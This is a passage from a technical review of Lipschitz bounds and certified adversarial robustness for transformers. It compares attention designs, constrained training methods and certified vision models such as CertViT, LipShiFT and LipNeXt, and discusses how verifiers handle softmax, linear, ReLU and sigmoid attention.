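In the example with tokens 0, t and −t, and with A = 1, the derivative at x = 0 is 1 − 2ηt²/3. At the largest allowed step, η = 2/t², the derivative is −1/3 for every t.

The feed-forward layer follows the same pattern. It computes x − s · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with s at most 2/‖W‖², which keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. Convolutional networks with certificates already use this layer. Brau and colleagues list it as CPL, with s = 2/‖W‖².

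However, the constant of 1 for attention holds only when x moves and the other tokens stay fixed. An attacker who changes an image can move all the tokens together. Suppose the tokens are numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 and A = 1, so that η may be as large as 8. If every token is 0.4, the layer maps each one to 0.4 − 8 · 0.4 = −2.8. If every token is 0.41, the result is −2.87, so the outputs move seven times as far as the inputs. A smaller η reduces this effect but also limits how much each layer can change the tokens.

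Furuya and colleagues prove that the layer also has a finite constant with respect to the context, meaning the tokens that x attends to. They measure the distance between two contexts by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that tokens must travel to turn one context into the other. They do not give this constant explicitly. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) works out a bound for the attention part, before multiplication by η. If all matrices have norm 1 and no token is longer than R, it is

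e^(4R²) · (1 + R²).

That is 109 for R = 1 and 44 million for R = 2. The exponential allows for a token that makes up a tiny share of the context but gets nearly all the attention. If change is instead measured by the token that moves furthest, Emadi's argument gives 1 + R², without the exponential. A whole layer's constant is then at most 1 + η(1 + R²), which is finite and independent of sequence length but still above 1.

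### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Furuya and colleagues prove that their limits on the Lipschitz constant do not make a network too rigid to approximate functions that satisfy the same limits. The result covers any function of a token and its context, on a bounded set, that outputs a single number and is 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the context. For any error tolerance, some network of their type satisfies both limits and matches the function to within that tolerance at every input. This holds for contexts of any length.

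For any two inputs, the proof constructs a network that takes prescribed values at both, provided the values are close enough together to satisfy the Lipschitz limits. It then combines many such networks using maxima and minima, which the architecture can compute by running two networks side by side. Taking maxima and minima does not raise the Lipschitz constant, so the combined network still satisfies the limits.

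The theorem leaves several practical questions open:

- It does not bound the number of layers or their width, and it does not show that training would find the right weights.
- It puts no limit on the first and last linear maps of the network. It counts only networks that respect the limits as a whole, so multiplying the layers' constants may not be enough to certify them.
- It covers one output, whereas a classifier needs a score for every class. Furuya and colleagues expect that several outputs would need a different proof, because vectors have no natural maximum.
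- The allowed step size in each layer depends on the set of vectors that can reach it, which they describe as difficult to estimate.

They ran no experiments, so the accuracy of a trained model of this kind is unknown. *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, an anonymous 2026 paper they cite, also starts from convex functions but replaces the explicit step with a proximal map, which finds the next point by solving a small minimization problem. For a fixed convex function, this map is 1-Lipschitz at any step size.

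### Comparing the constants

For comparison, the table includes L2 attention and ordinary dot-product attention. The bound for dot-product attention is from Castin and colleagues. The last column assumes weight norms of 1.

| Design | What it changes | Norm | Growth of the bound with N tokens | Small enough for a useful certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product attention on bounded tokens | Nothing | ℓ2 | √N | No: about 90,000 for a BERT-size layer with 512 tokens |
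| L2 attention | Score, value projection, shared query and key matrix | ℓ2 | √N · log N | For one layer and short inputs: 10.2 with 64 tokens |
| Scaled cosine similarity attention | Lengths of queries, keys and values | ℓ2 | N² as published, none for the furthest-moving token | No, unless ε_c is large |
| Lipschitz normalization | Size of the scores | ℓ2 | None | For one or two layers: about 11 per head, but with nearly uniform attention on long inputs |
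| Gradient-step attention | Sign and size of the attention branch, shared value matrix | ℓ2 for the token, Wasserstein-1 for its context | None | Yes if only one query moves, not yet if the whole input moves |

Gradient-step attention is the most promising of these designs for deep networks because only it stops residual additions from multiplying the bound, at least for a fixed context. The other designs need small residual weights for that. They also need small weight matrices, because their bounds grow with the norms of those matrices and the attention formula doesn't stop the norms from growing during training.

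## How much accuracy is lost when a whole transformer has a small Lipschitz bound?

With current methods, a language model loses almost half its accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limited every weight matrix throughout training. Its 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicts the next token correctly 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for a model without limits. Image classifiers lose less, and some have useful certificates even on ImageNet, but the best no longer contain attention.

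### Keeping every matrix small

Muon, a newer optimizer, limits how much one training step can raise a matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. It makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, and none of them exceeds the learning rate η. AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, does not limit this increase.

With Muon, ordinary weight decay puts a strict limit on the norm of a weight matrix. Weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at every step, where λ is the strength of the decay and η is the learning rate. Once the norm reaches 1/λ, the decay reduces it by η and the update adds at most η, so it can't rise further. With λ = 0.1, for example, the limit is 10.

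Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same factor, including small ones that don't affect the bound. Spectral normalization, an older method, also rescales the whole matrix. Newhouse and colleagues therefore designed the spectral soft cap, which acts mainly on large singular values. It replaces each singular value s with s − αs³, then applies s + αs³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 drops to 0.973, while one of 0.1 changes by less than a millionth. They choose α based on the learning rate so that the cap cancels the largest growth a Muon step can cause.

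They compared optimizers and constraints by training 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's plays. For both kinds of network, Muon reached lower losses with lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. They also attacked two of the fully connected networks, both with 45 percent clean accuracy. The one with a Lipschitz bound of 15 kept more of its accuracy than the one with a bound of 7,619.

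### Bounding the blocks

Small matrices are not enough, because residual additions and attention can still make the bound grow. The 145-million-parameter model has 12 blocks and therefore 24 residual additions. Newhouse and colleagues replaced each x + g(x) with

(23/24) · x + (1/24) · g(x).

If g has a constant of at most 1, so does this weighted average, and depth no longer increases the bound.

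They kept dot-product attention but divided the scores by d instead of √d. If the size of a vector is the root mean square of its coordinates, the constant of attention is then at most

max(1, V · max(Q, K)),

where Q, K and V are the largest sizes of any query, key and value. The constant is therefore 1 if no size exceeds 1. Queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, so a change in the tokens counts three times, and the model divides the output of attention by 3 to offset this. It has no layer normalization. Its feed-forward layers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its steepest slope of 1.1289.

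This design makes attention less selective. With all sizes at 1 and scores divided by d, every score lies between −1 and 1, so a head can give one token at most e² (about 7.4) times as much weight as another. Among 1,000 tokens, no token can get more than about 0.7 percent of the attention. This limit may explain part of the accuracy loss.

Like Emadi's bound, this one does not depend on sequence length, and a certificate would let all tokens change at once. However, the bound also measures the output by its root mean square, which makes it less useful for certification than it looks. The root mean square of 50,000 scores hardly changes when two of them move, but two are enough to change the prediction. With n scores, the margin can shrink by up to √(2n) times the root mean square change, a factor of 316 for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A bound of 10 and a margin of 2 therefore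 certify a radius of only about 0.0006, while the embeddings have a size of up to 1.

### What the language models achieved

The Shakespeare models, which have three blocks and about two million parameters, predict one character at a time. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60 percent of the characters correctly and had a validation loss of 1.29. A published baseline twice as deep had a loss of 1.47, but it used AdamW and may not have been tuned carefully, so the comparison doesn't show that the constraint improves accuracy. Loosening the bound to about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20. The text has only 65 different characters, so the factor √(2n) is about 11, and a bound of 2 with a margin of 2 certifies a radius of about 0.09.

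The next table shows the results on internet text. The last column gives the largest number that appeared inside each network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, with normalization | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Matrix norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
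| Matrix norms up to 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Matrix norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | 10^130 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |

On average, the model with a bound of 10 gives the correct next token about a sixth of the probability that the unrestricted model does. Matching the unrestricted model took four times as much training text and a bound of 10^264. The paper's table has no model with a bound between 10 and 10^105, so it's unclear how much accuracy a model with a bound of 1,000 or a million would lose.

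The bound of 10 is probably slightly too low. Newhouse and colleagues divide the Lipschitz constant of each feed-forward layer by 1.1289 in their formula, although the rescaled GELU already has a constant of 1. Correcting this would raise the bound by about 6 percent.

The weight limits did help with stability. They let the architecture train without any normalization, whereas it diverged without them. The LipsFormer row comes from a reimplementation in which only the starting weights are limited. LipsFormer's official code sets the constant ε_c in its attention formula to zero, which gives no finite bound, so Newhouse and colleagues had to change it.

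### Why a bound of 10^264 certifies nothing

The figure of 10^264 is an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, and nobody has observed the model amplifying a change by nearly that much. The calculation assumes that every layer enlarges its input as much as its matrices allow. With all norms at 16, one block could enlarge a vector almost 50-fold, and 12 blocks could enlarge it by a factor of about 10^20. The attention bound grows with the square of the vectors' size, so the last attention layer alone contributes a factor of about 10^40. Multiplying the factors for all layers gives roughly the reported figure.

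The vectors actually stayed small, with no entry above 160, which suggests that the bound is extremely loose. But activation size doesn't measure sensitivity, and measurements at test inputs could miss the small regions where attention's output changes sharply.

A certificate can be based only on the proven bound. With a margin of 2, a Lipschitz bound of 10^264 gives a certified radius below 10^−263. Computers usually store embeddings as 32-bit numbers, which are about 10^−7 apart near 1, so the certified ball contains no storable input except the original.

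A small Lipschitz bound can also be misleading. Dividing all of this model's scores by 10^264 would lower its bound to 1 without changing any prediction, but the margins would shrink by the same factor, so the certificates would remain useless. A bound is therefore informative only together with the margins. Certified accuracy at a stated radius accounts for both, but Newhouse and colleagues did not report it for their transformers.

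*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) reports certificates for language tasks. Its method makes every linear operation in attention orthogonal, so these operations preserve the length of vectors, and it combines the Lipschitz constants of the softmax's elements in a weighted sum. According to the paper, the resulting transformers have better certificates than those from earlier methods.

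### Shrinking a pretrained vision transformer

Most certificates based on Lipschitz bounds are for images. In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) tried to obtain them from existing vision transformers without training from scratch. They first replaced dot-product attention with L2 attention and trained only the new attention layers.

They then processed each layer separately, alternating between two steps. One step moved every weight toward zero by 0.01 and set any weight already within 0.01 of zero to zero, which tends to lower the matrix norm. The other adjusted the weights to keep the layer's outputs on training images close to the original outputs. They then fine-tuned the whole network to recover lost accuracy.

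They applied this to 14 models pretrained on ImageNet. Switching to L2 attention lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 points. This is useful evidence because Kim and colleagues had tested L2 attention only on small language models. Shrinking the weights lowered accuracy by another 3.7 to 5.9 points.

Only the two smallest of the 14 models had nonzero certified accuracy. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, ViT-Tiny had a certified accuracy of 21.7 percent and a clean accuracy of 57.9 percent, with a Lipschitz bound of 10.9. DeiT-Tiny, a similar model with a different training recipe, had a certified accuracy of 17.3 percent and a clean accuracy of 67.2 percent. The bound of ViT-Large fell from about 10^38 to 1.7 billion, which is still far too high for certification.

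Gupta and Verma also attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the loss. ViT-Large still classified 74.8 percent of 1,000 test images correctly. Either its zero certified accuracy comes mostly from a loose bound, or the attack missed many harmful changes.

Their smaller models show the opposite problem. They trained a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and certified 2.3 percent of the test images. Under attack, the model classified only 13.1 percent correctly, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified more.

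It is also unclear whether the certificates are valid. Pretrained models of these types usually use standard layer normalization, whose Lipschitz constant can be in the hundreds. Gupta and Verma explain how they bound attention, linear layers, convolutions and GELU, but their explanation doesn't mention normalization. If the models kept normalization's division by the standard deviation and the calculation left it out, the certified figures are unproven.

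### Moving channels instead of computing attention

Attention passes information between image patches, but simpler operations can too. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced the convolutional network LiResNet, suggests a spatial MLP. The MLP mixes patches using learned weights that are the same for every image, so its Lipschitz constant is that of a fixed matrix.

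Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, used a shift operation, which has no learned weights. Their model, LipShiFT, modifies ShiftViT, a vision transformer without attention. Each patch has a vector of many channels, and the model moves some of these channels to the neighboring patches. The next layer then combines a patch's own channels with those from its neighbors, so information can travel across the whole image over many layers. Moving numbers around doesn't change the length of the whole input vector, so the shift has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

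Menon and colleagues also replaced normalization with CenterNorm and GELU with MaxMin, which sorts pairs of numbers and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They trained with a loss function called EMMA, which raises the score of every rival class by the amount that a perturbation of the chosen radius could add according to the Lipschitz bound. The loss is low only when the network predicts the correct class by a margin large enough for a certificate.

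LipShiFT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 63.2 percent. The paper reports 65.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Its conclusion mistakenly describes the AutoAttack results as certified, but they are only an upper limit on valid certified accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images. On all three datasets, certified accuracy is 1.3 to 4 points lower than accuracy under AutoAttack. If the certificates are valid, little of the gap between certified and clean accuracy comes from loose bounds.

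These certified results are questionable, however, because of how the paper treats dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Menon and colleagues multiply the finished network's Lipschitz bound by 1 minus the dropout rate. But PyTorch, the software they used, compensates for dropout during training and switches it off afterward, so the finished network does not become less sensitive. With a dropout rate of 0.6, the certified radii would be 2.5 times too large. The paper's tests fit this explanation, because a dropout rate of 0.6 gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy. Menon and colleagues also attribute the high certified accuracy to this adjustment.

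The LipShiFT paper also misstates the size of its main competitor, CertViT. It lists CertViT's Tiny-ImageNet model at 91 million parameters and concludes that LipShiFT does better with about half as many. The CertViT paper gives about 9.1 million, so LipShiFT is about five times as large.

### A network that preserves distances

LipNeXt has the strongest certificates of these models. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, dropped attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control, and dropped convolutions as well. One block computes

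σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

X contains the channels of all patches, p is a learned code for the patches' positions, S is the shift and b is a bias. R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels within each patch. Because of R, the shift does not always move the same channels. The function σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

Every operation in the block except the absolute value preserves the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the operations' Lipschitz constants therefore gives a bound of 1 at any depth, and this bound is fairly tight because only the absolute value can shrink distances. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on each channel separately and wrapping around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the channel, possibly with a change of sign.

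Ordinary training would quickly make the matrices non-orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, which is computationally intensive, so they approximate it with the first few terms of its series. This is accurate because training steps are small. Once per epoch, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

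Shifting a quarter of the channels gave a certified accuracy of 73.2 percent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 53.6 percent without the shift and to 67.4 percent when all the channels were shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that a patch needs to keep some channels in place to retain information about its original position.

The next table compares the three methods, excluding models trained with additional computer-generated images. The attack is PGD for CertViT and the stronger AutoAttack for LipShiFT.

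| Dataset | Radius (ℓ2) | Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | CertViT | 1.1 million | 97.8% | 64.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | CertViT | 4.1 million | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipShiFT | 49 million | 71.8% | 65.0% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | not reported | 73.2% |
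| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | CertViT | 4.9 million | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipShiFT | 49 million | 43.3% | 37.0% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | not reported | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | CertViT | 9.1 million | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | LipShiFT | 49 million | 36.2% | 32.1% | 28.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | not reported | 35.0% |
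| ImageNet | 36/255 | CertViT (ViT-Tiny) | 5.2 million | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | not reported | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | not reported | 22.4% |

The radius of 36/255, about 0.14, is small. It allows one color value of one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value moves by less than a tenth of a step. But the certificate covers every change within that radius, including those an attacker designs.

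Even this lowers clean accuracy a lot. LipNeXt reaches 57.0 percent on ImageNet with two billion parameters, while an ordinary ViT-Base reaches about 82 percent with less than a twentieth as many parameters. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for the radius of 1, and its accuracy is another 16 points lower.

Larger networks lose less accuracy. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, making LipNeXt four times wider raised clean accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Adding depth stopped improving certified accuracy at about 64 layers. More training images also help. With computer-generated images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 92.7 percent clean and 81.7 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

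All these figures also depend on the software that computes the constants. CertViT and LipShiFT estimate matrix norms with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz bound too small and the certified radius too large. They add that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic can affect whether its constant is valid. They also cite Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a certified training method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

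### Whether attention is the obstacle

The strongest certified image models in this comparison do not use attention. One likely reason is that a single Lipschitz bound for all inputs is loose for attention. Attention shrinks some differences between inputs and stretches others, and a global bound has to allow for the stretching in every layer, even if it rarely happens. Shifts and orthogonal matrices preserve every distance, so multiplying their Lipschitz constants does not loosen the bound.

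Gupta and Verma's results support this to some extent, because they also applied their weight-shrinking method to convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with 2.5 million parameters reached 81.2 percent clean and 69.1 percent certified accuracy. Their vision transformer, which had more parameters, reached only 75.1 percent clean and 33.1 percent certified accuracy. Before they shrank the weights, the transformer was 3.2 points less accurate than the convolutional network, so that gap can't explain most of the difference in certified accuracy.

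Attention models may still be able to have good certificates despite this comparison. The CertViT procedure preserves the layers' original outputs and does not directly reward large margins, which can matter as much as the bound itself. CertViT's ViT-Small had no certificates on ImageNet with a bound of 72.9, while LipShiFT's reported bound on CIFAR-10 is much higher, at 192. At a radius of 36/255, the margin must be about 0.2 times the bound, which is 15 for ViT-Small and 38 for LipShiFT. LipShiFT can reach such margins because its loss function penalizes smaller ones, although the comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

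Removing attention is not enough by itself either. Menon and colleagues list a LiResNet with the same number of parameters as LipShiFT, also trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images. It reaches 82.1 percent clean and 70.0 percent certified accuracy, while LipShiFT reaches 73.6 and 65.2 percent. LipNeXt, at a similar size of 64 million parameters and without generated images, reaches 81.5 and 71.2 percent, so the shift alone can't explain LipNeXt's results.

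Furuya and colleagues' approximation theorem for gradient-step attention is also evidence against a fundamental limit. None of these papers trained an attention model of LipNeXt's size with orthogonal matrices and a margin loss, which would be a much fairer test. For now, the results show that current methods are weak and suggest that attention may be at a disadvantage under global bounds.

Language models may lose more accuracy than image models when fixed shifts replace attention. A shift moves information by the same distance whatever the input contains. This works reasonably well for images because nearby patches are usually related, but in a text the relevant word may be hundreds of tokens back and in a different place each time. A model with fixed shifts would have to carry that word through many layers, whether or not it turned out to be needed.

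## What do linear, ReLU and sigmoid attention remove, and what stays hard?

Linear, ReLU and sigmoid attention drop the softmax but keep the queries, keys and values, so the layer can still weight tokens by their content. This is a less drastic change than replacing attention with fixed shifts. Each variant removes some of the operations that a verifier has to relax, but all still multiply queries by keys and weights by values. Most also lose a useful property of softmax attention, which is that its outputs are weighted averages of the values.

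### Which operations disappear

Softmax attention is a chain of a product (the score), an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal, a product (the weight) and another product (the weighted sum). The alternatives differ in what they do between the score and the weighted sum. Unnormalized linear attention does nothing there and uses the score itself as the weight:

y_i = Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j.

*Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) studies linear attention, which is fast on long inputs because it doesn't require going through every pair of tokens. A program can combine all the keys and values into one matrix and then apply that matrix to each query.

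Normalized linear attention passes queries and keys through a feature map φ, a function whose outputs are never negative, and then divides by the total:

y_i = Σ_j (φ(q_i) · φ(k_j)) v_j / Σ_j φ(q_i) · φ(k_j).

For ReLU attention, Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, divide by the number of tokens n:

y_i = (1/n) · Σ_j ReLU(q_i · k_j / √d) v_j.

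This division is harmless for a verifier because n does not vary over the ball. Sigmoid attention, in the version of Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, is

y_i = Σ_j σ(q_i · k_j / √d + b) v_j, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and b = −log n.

The sigmoid σ contains an exponential and a reciprocal, but both depend only on the same score, so a verifier can bound the whole curve at once.

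| Attention | Function applied before weighting | Divides by an uncertain sum? | Products of uncertain quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exponential | Yes | Score, weight, weighted sum |
| Unnormalized linear | None | No | Score, weighted sum |
| Normalized linear | Feature map on queries and keys | Yes | Score, weight, weighted sum |
| ReLU | ReLU | No | Score, weighted sum |
| Sigmoid | Sigmoid | No | Score, weighted sum |

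Sigmoid attention removes the steps after the exponential but keeps most of its curvature. When a score is well below log n, where n is the number of tokens, the sigmoid is almost proportional to the exponential. For 100 tokens and a score between 0.5 and 1.5, the chord that bounds the function from above is 13 percent too high at the midpoint for the exponential and 12 percent too high for the sigmoid. ReLU needs no relaxation on this interval because the score is always positive.

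Normalized linear attention can add a problem for verification. If φ can output zeros, the lower bound on the denominator may reach zero, and the bounds then grow without limit, as they do in layer normalization.

### Outputs are no longer averages

If every value lies between −1 and 1, so does every output of softmax attention, even if the verifier knows nothing about the scores. With 100 tokens and scores between 0 and 1, the outputs of unnormalized linear attention can lie anywhere between −100 and 100. ReLU attention divides by the number of tokens, which brings the range back to between −1 and 1 as long as no score exceeds 1. Scores of up to 10 would widen the range to ±10.

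How a verifier handles the weights determines whether it benefits from the averaging. The next table covers 100 tokens with known values, where each score can vary independently between 0.5 and 1.5. For normalized linear attention, the unnormalized weights vary in that range. All rows except the second give exact output ranges.

| Attention | All values are 1 | Half the values are 1, half are −1 |
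|---|---|---|
| Softmax | exactly 1 | −0.46 to 0.46 |
| Softmax, with each weight bounded separately | 0.37 to 2.67 | −1.15 to 1.15 |
| Normalized linear | exactly 1 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| ReLU | 0.50 to 1.50 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | 1.62 to 4.29 | −1.33 to 1.33 |
| Unnormalized linear | 50 to 150 | −50 to 50 |

The absolute sizes mean little because later layers can rescale them. The ratio of the upper to the lower bound in the first column is more informative. It is 1 for softmax, about 3 for ReLU and sigmoid attention, and 7 for softmax when the verifier bounds each weight separately, without using the fact that the weights add up to 1. Replacing softmax with ReLU or sigmoid attention would therefore help a verifier that ignores this constraint but hurt one that uses it.

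Rezazadeh and Davoodi proved that a verifier can quickly compute the exact range of a softmax-weighted sum when the values are fixed and each score lies in a known interval. Their proof requires only that the exponentials are positive and lie in known intervals, so the same method should work for normalized linear attention with positive weights.

They also note that their method still ignores two correlations. Scores are correlated with each other because they share queries and keys, and with values because both come from the same tokens. Removing the softmax doesn't eliminate either correlation.

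### How steep the variants are

Unnormalized linear attention is a cubic function of its input, since each term multiplies a query, a key and a value. Henry and colleagues note that a stack of l such layers is a polynomial of degree 3^l, so 12 layers give degree 531,441. The slope of a cubic grows with the square of its input, so unnormalized linear attention, like softmax dot-product attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

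The earlier example with the tokens 0, t and −t shows how similar the variants are. This is the slope of the first output with respect to the first token:

| Attention | Slope | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (1 + 2t²)/3 | 67 |
| Unnormalized linear | 2t² | 200 |
| Unnormalized linear, divided by the number of tokens | 2t²/3 | 67 |
| ReLU | t²/3 | 33 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 + 3t²/8 | 38 |

Normalized linear attention requires a different example, because the query cancels when tokens are single numbers. Suppose each token has one coordinate for its key and another for its value, and two tokens have equal keys but the values t and −t. A small change to one key shifts some weight between them, and the output moves at a rate proportional to t. Since t can be arbitrarily large, this variant has no finite Lipschitz constant either.

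For sigmoid attention, Ramapuram and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant near a given input is at most

‖W^V‖ · (s + 2s′ · ‖A‖ · m).

Here s is n times the largest sigmoid weight, s′ is n times the sigmoid's steepest slope at any score, A is the product of the query and key matrices (divided by √d), and m is the mean squared length of the tokens. If no score exceeds μ in magnitude, setting b = −log n keeps both s and s′ below e^μ for any number of tokens.

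Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constant of sigmoid attention grows at most like R² for tokens of length up to R. They contrast this with softmax attention, for which Castin and colleagues found inputs where it grows exponentially in R². The comparison is uneven because the R² growth assumes that μ stays fixed, but scores also grow with the square of the token length. The exponential growth for softmax also requires extremely long sequences, and on those, sigmoid attention's constant grows exponentially too.

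The next table compares the bounds for 1,000 single-number tokens, with all weights equal to 1. For such tokens, the sigmoid formula holds for both the whole sequence and the token that moves furthest.

| Largest token R | Softmax, whole sequence (Castin and colleagues) | Softmax, furthest-moving token (Emadi) | Sigmoid, either norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 442 | 9 | 444 |
| 3 | 988 | 19 | 5,390 |

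For the whole sequence, sigmoid attention has a much better bound than softmax at R = 1 and a much worse one at R = 3. For the furthest-moving token, softmax always has the better bound, because Emadi's argument relies on outputs being averages. The sigmoid outputs themselves can also move much further. If all 1,000 tokens move from 1 to 2, the softmax outputs also move from 1 to 2, but the sigmoid outputs move from 2.7 to about 104.

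Inputs in practice may be much less extreme. Ramapuram and colleagues computed exact local Lipschitz constants, with ten trials at each of several sequence lengths. Sigmoid attention with b = −log n had lower constants than softmax, and both were well below their theoretical bounds. This supports the claim that sigmoid attention trains more smoothly, but such measurements don't prove a bound that holds for every input.

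*Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a paper on sigmoid attention in models of single-cell data, gives a weaker argument for the same claim. It cites an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of softmax that grows exponentially with the size of the scores. But that constant is at most 1/2, so the bound is extremely loose for large scores and does not show that softmax is steep. Luo and colleagues give 1/4 for the sigmoid, but these constants alone don't determine which attention layer is steeper, because the slope also depends on the products with keys and values.

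### Which verifiers could benefit

Unnormalized linear attention suits verifiers that work with polynomials. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, describe a method that finds the exact certified radius in the ℓ2 norm:

1. For each rival class, write down the equations that the nearest input with tied scores must satisfy.
2. Find all solutions, including complex ones, by starting from a simpler system with known solutions and gradually deforming it into the required one.
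3. Keep the real solution closest to the input. Its distance is the radius for that class, and the smallest radius over all rival classes is the certified radius.

The work depends on the number of solutions in step 2. Alexandr and colleagues counted them for a single layer of unnormalized linear attention followed by a two-class linear classifier.

| Tokens × coordinates per token | Generic cubic polynomial | Attention with full-rank matrices | Attention with rank-1 scores and one output coordinate |
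|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 45 | 39 | 17 |
| 3 × 3 | 1,533 | 895 | 20 |
| 2 × 5 | 3,069 | 1,155 | 20 |

Attention's structure makes the problem easier than for an arbitrary cubic, and low-rank matrices make it much easier. But these inputs have at most ten numbers, while a sentence in the experiments of Shi and colleagues had up to 32 tokens with 256 coordinates each. Depth is an even bigger problem, because two layers give a polynomial of degree 9, and a generic polynomial of that degree in ten variables has about 1.4 billion solutions. The counts measure how hard verification would be, but they are not certificates for trained models, and the paper does not compare them with softmax attention.

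Verifiers can also use branch and bound on polynomials, splitting the input set into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough in each one. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) does this for networks without attention. To get a lower bound in a box, the method adds a quadratic that is zero at the corners and negative inside, and just large enough to make the function convex and so easy to minimize.

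For the product xy with x between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4, this lower bound has an average gap of 2/3, compared with 1 for the best linear bound. But the tighter bound is curved, so a verifier can't simply pass it to the next layer as it does with linear bounds.

A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two unknowns with a new variable. It arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that any matrix of actual products meets. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, applied this to ReLU networks and got meaningful robustness guarantees even for networks that had not been trained for this relaxation.

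Unnormalized linear and ReLU attention both fit this format because the scores are quadratic in the tokens, the outputs are quadratic in the weights and values, and ReLU can be written with quadratic constraints. Softmax does not fit because of its exponential.

Size is again the obstacle. One layer with four heads and 32 tokens has 4,096 attention scores, so a matrix with a row and a column for each score has almost 17 million entries.

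ReLU attention is also the most natural choice for exact solvers, because ReLU is piecewise linear. Sparsemax, which the next section covers, has the same advantage. But Somani points out that even with piecewise-linear scores, a solver still has to handle two kinds of products, queries times keys and weights times values. If every score keeps its sign throughout the ball, ReLU attention is a cubic polynomial there, which is simpler than softmax but still not linear.

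These arguments rest on the structure of the formulas. There appears to be no published experiment in which the same verifier certifies two trained transformers that differ only in whether they use softmax. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) comes closest, constructing test cases that are robust by design, so any failure to certify one comes from a limitation of the verifier.

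Some of these cases use softmax attention whose scores keep the same order throughout the ball. Others use normalized linear attention in which one key dominates. For example, a key with at least nine times the combined weight of all the others receives at least 90 percent of the attention. The two constructions differ in more than the softmax, so comparing a verifier's success on them would not isolate the softmax's effect.

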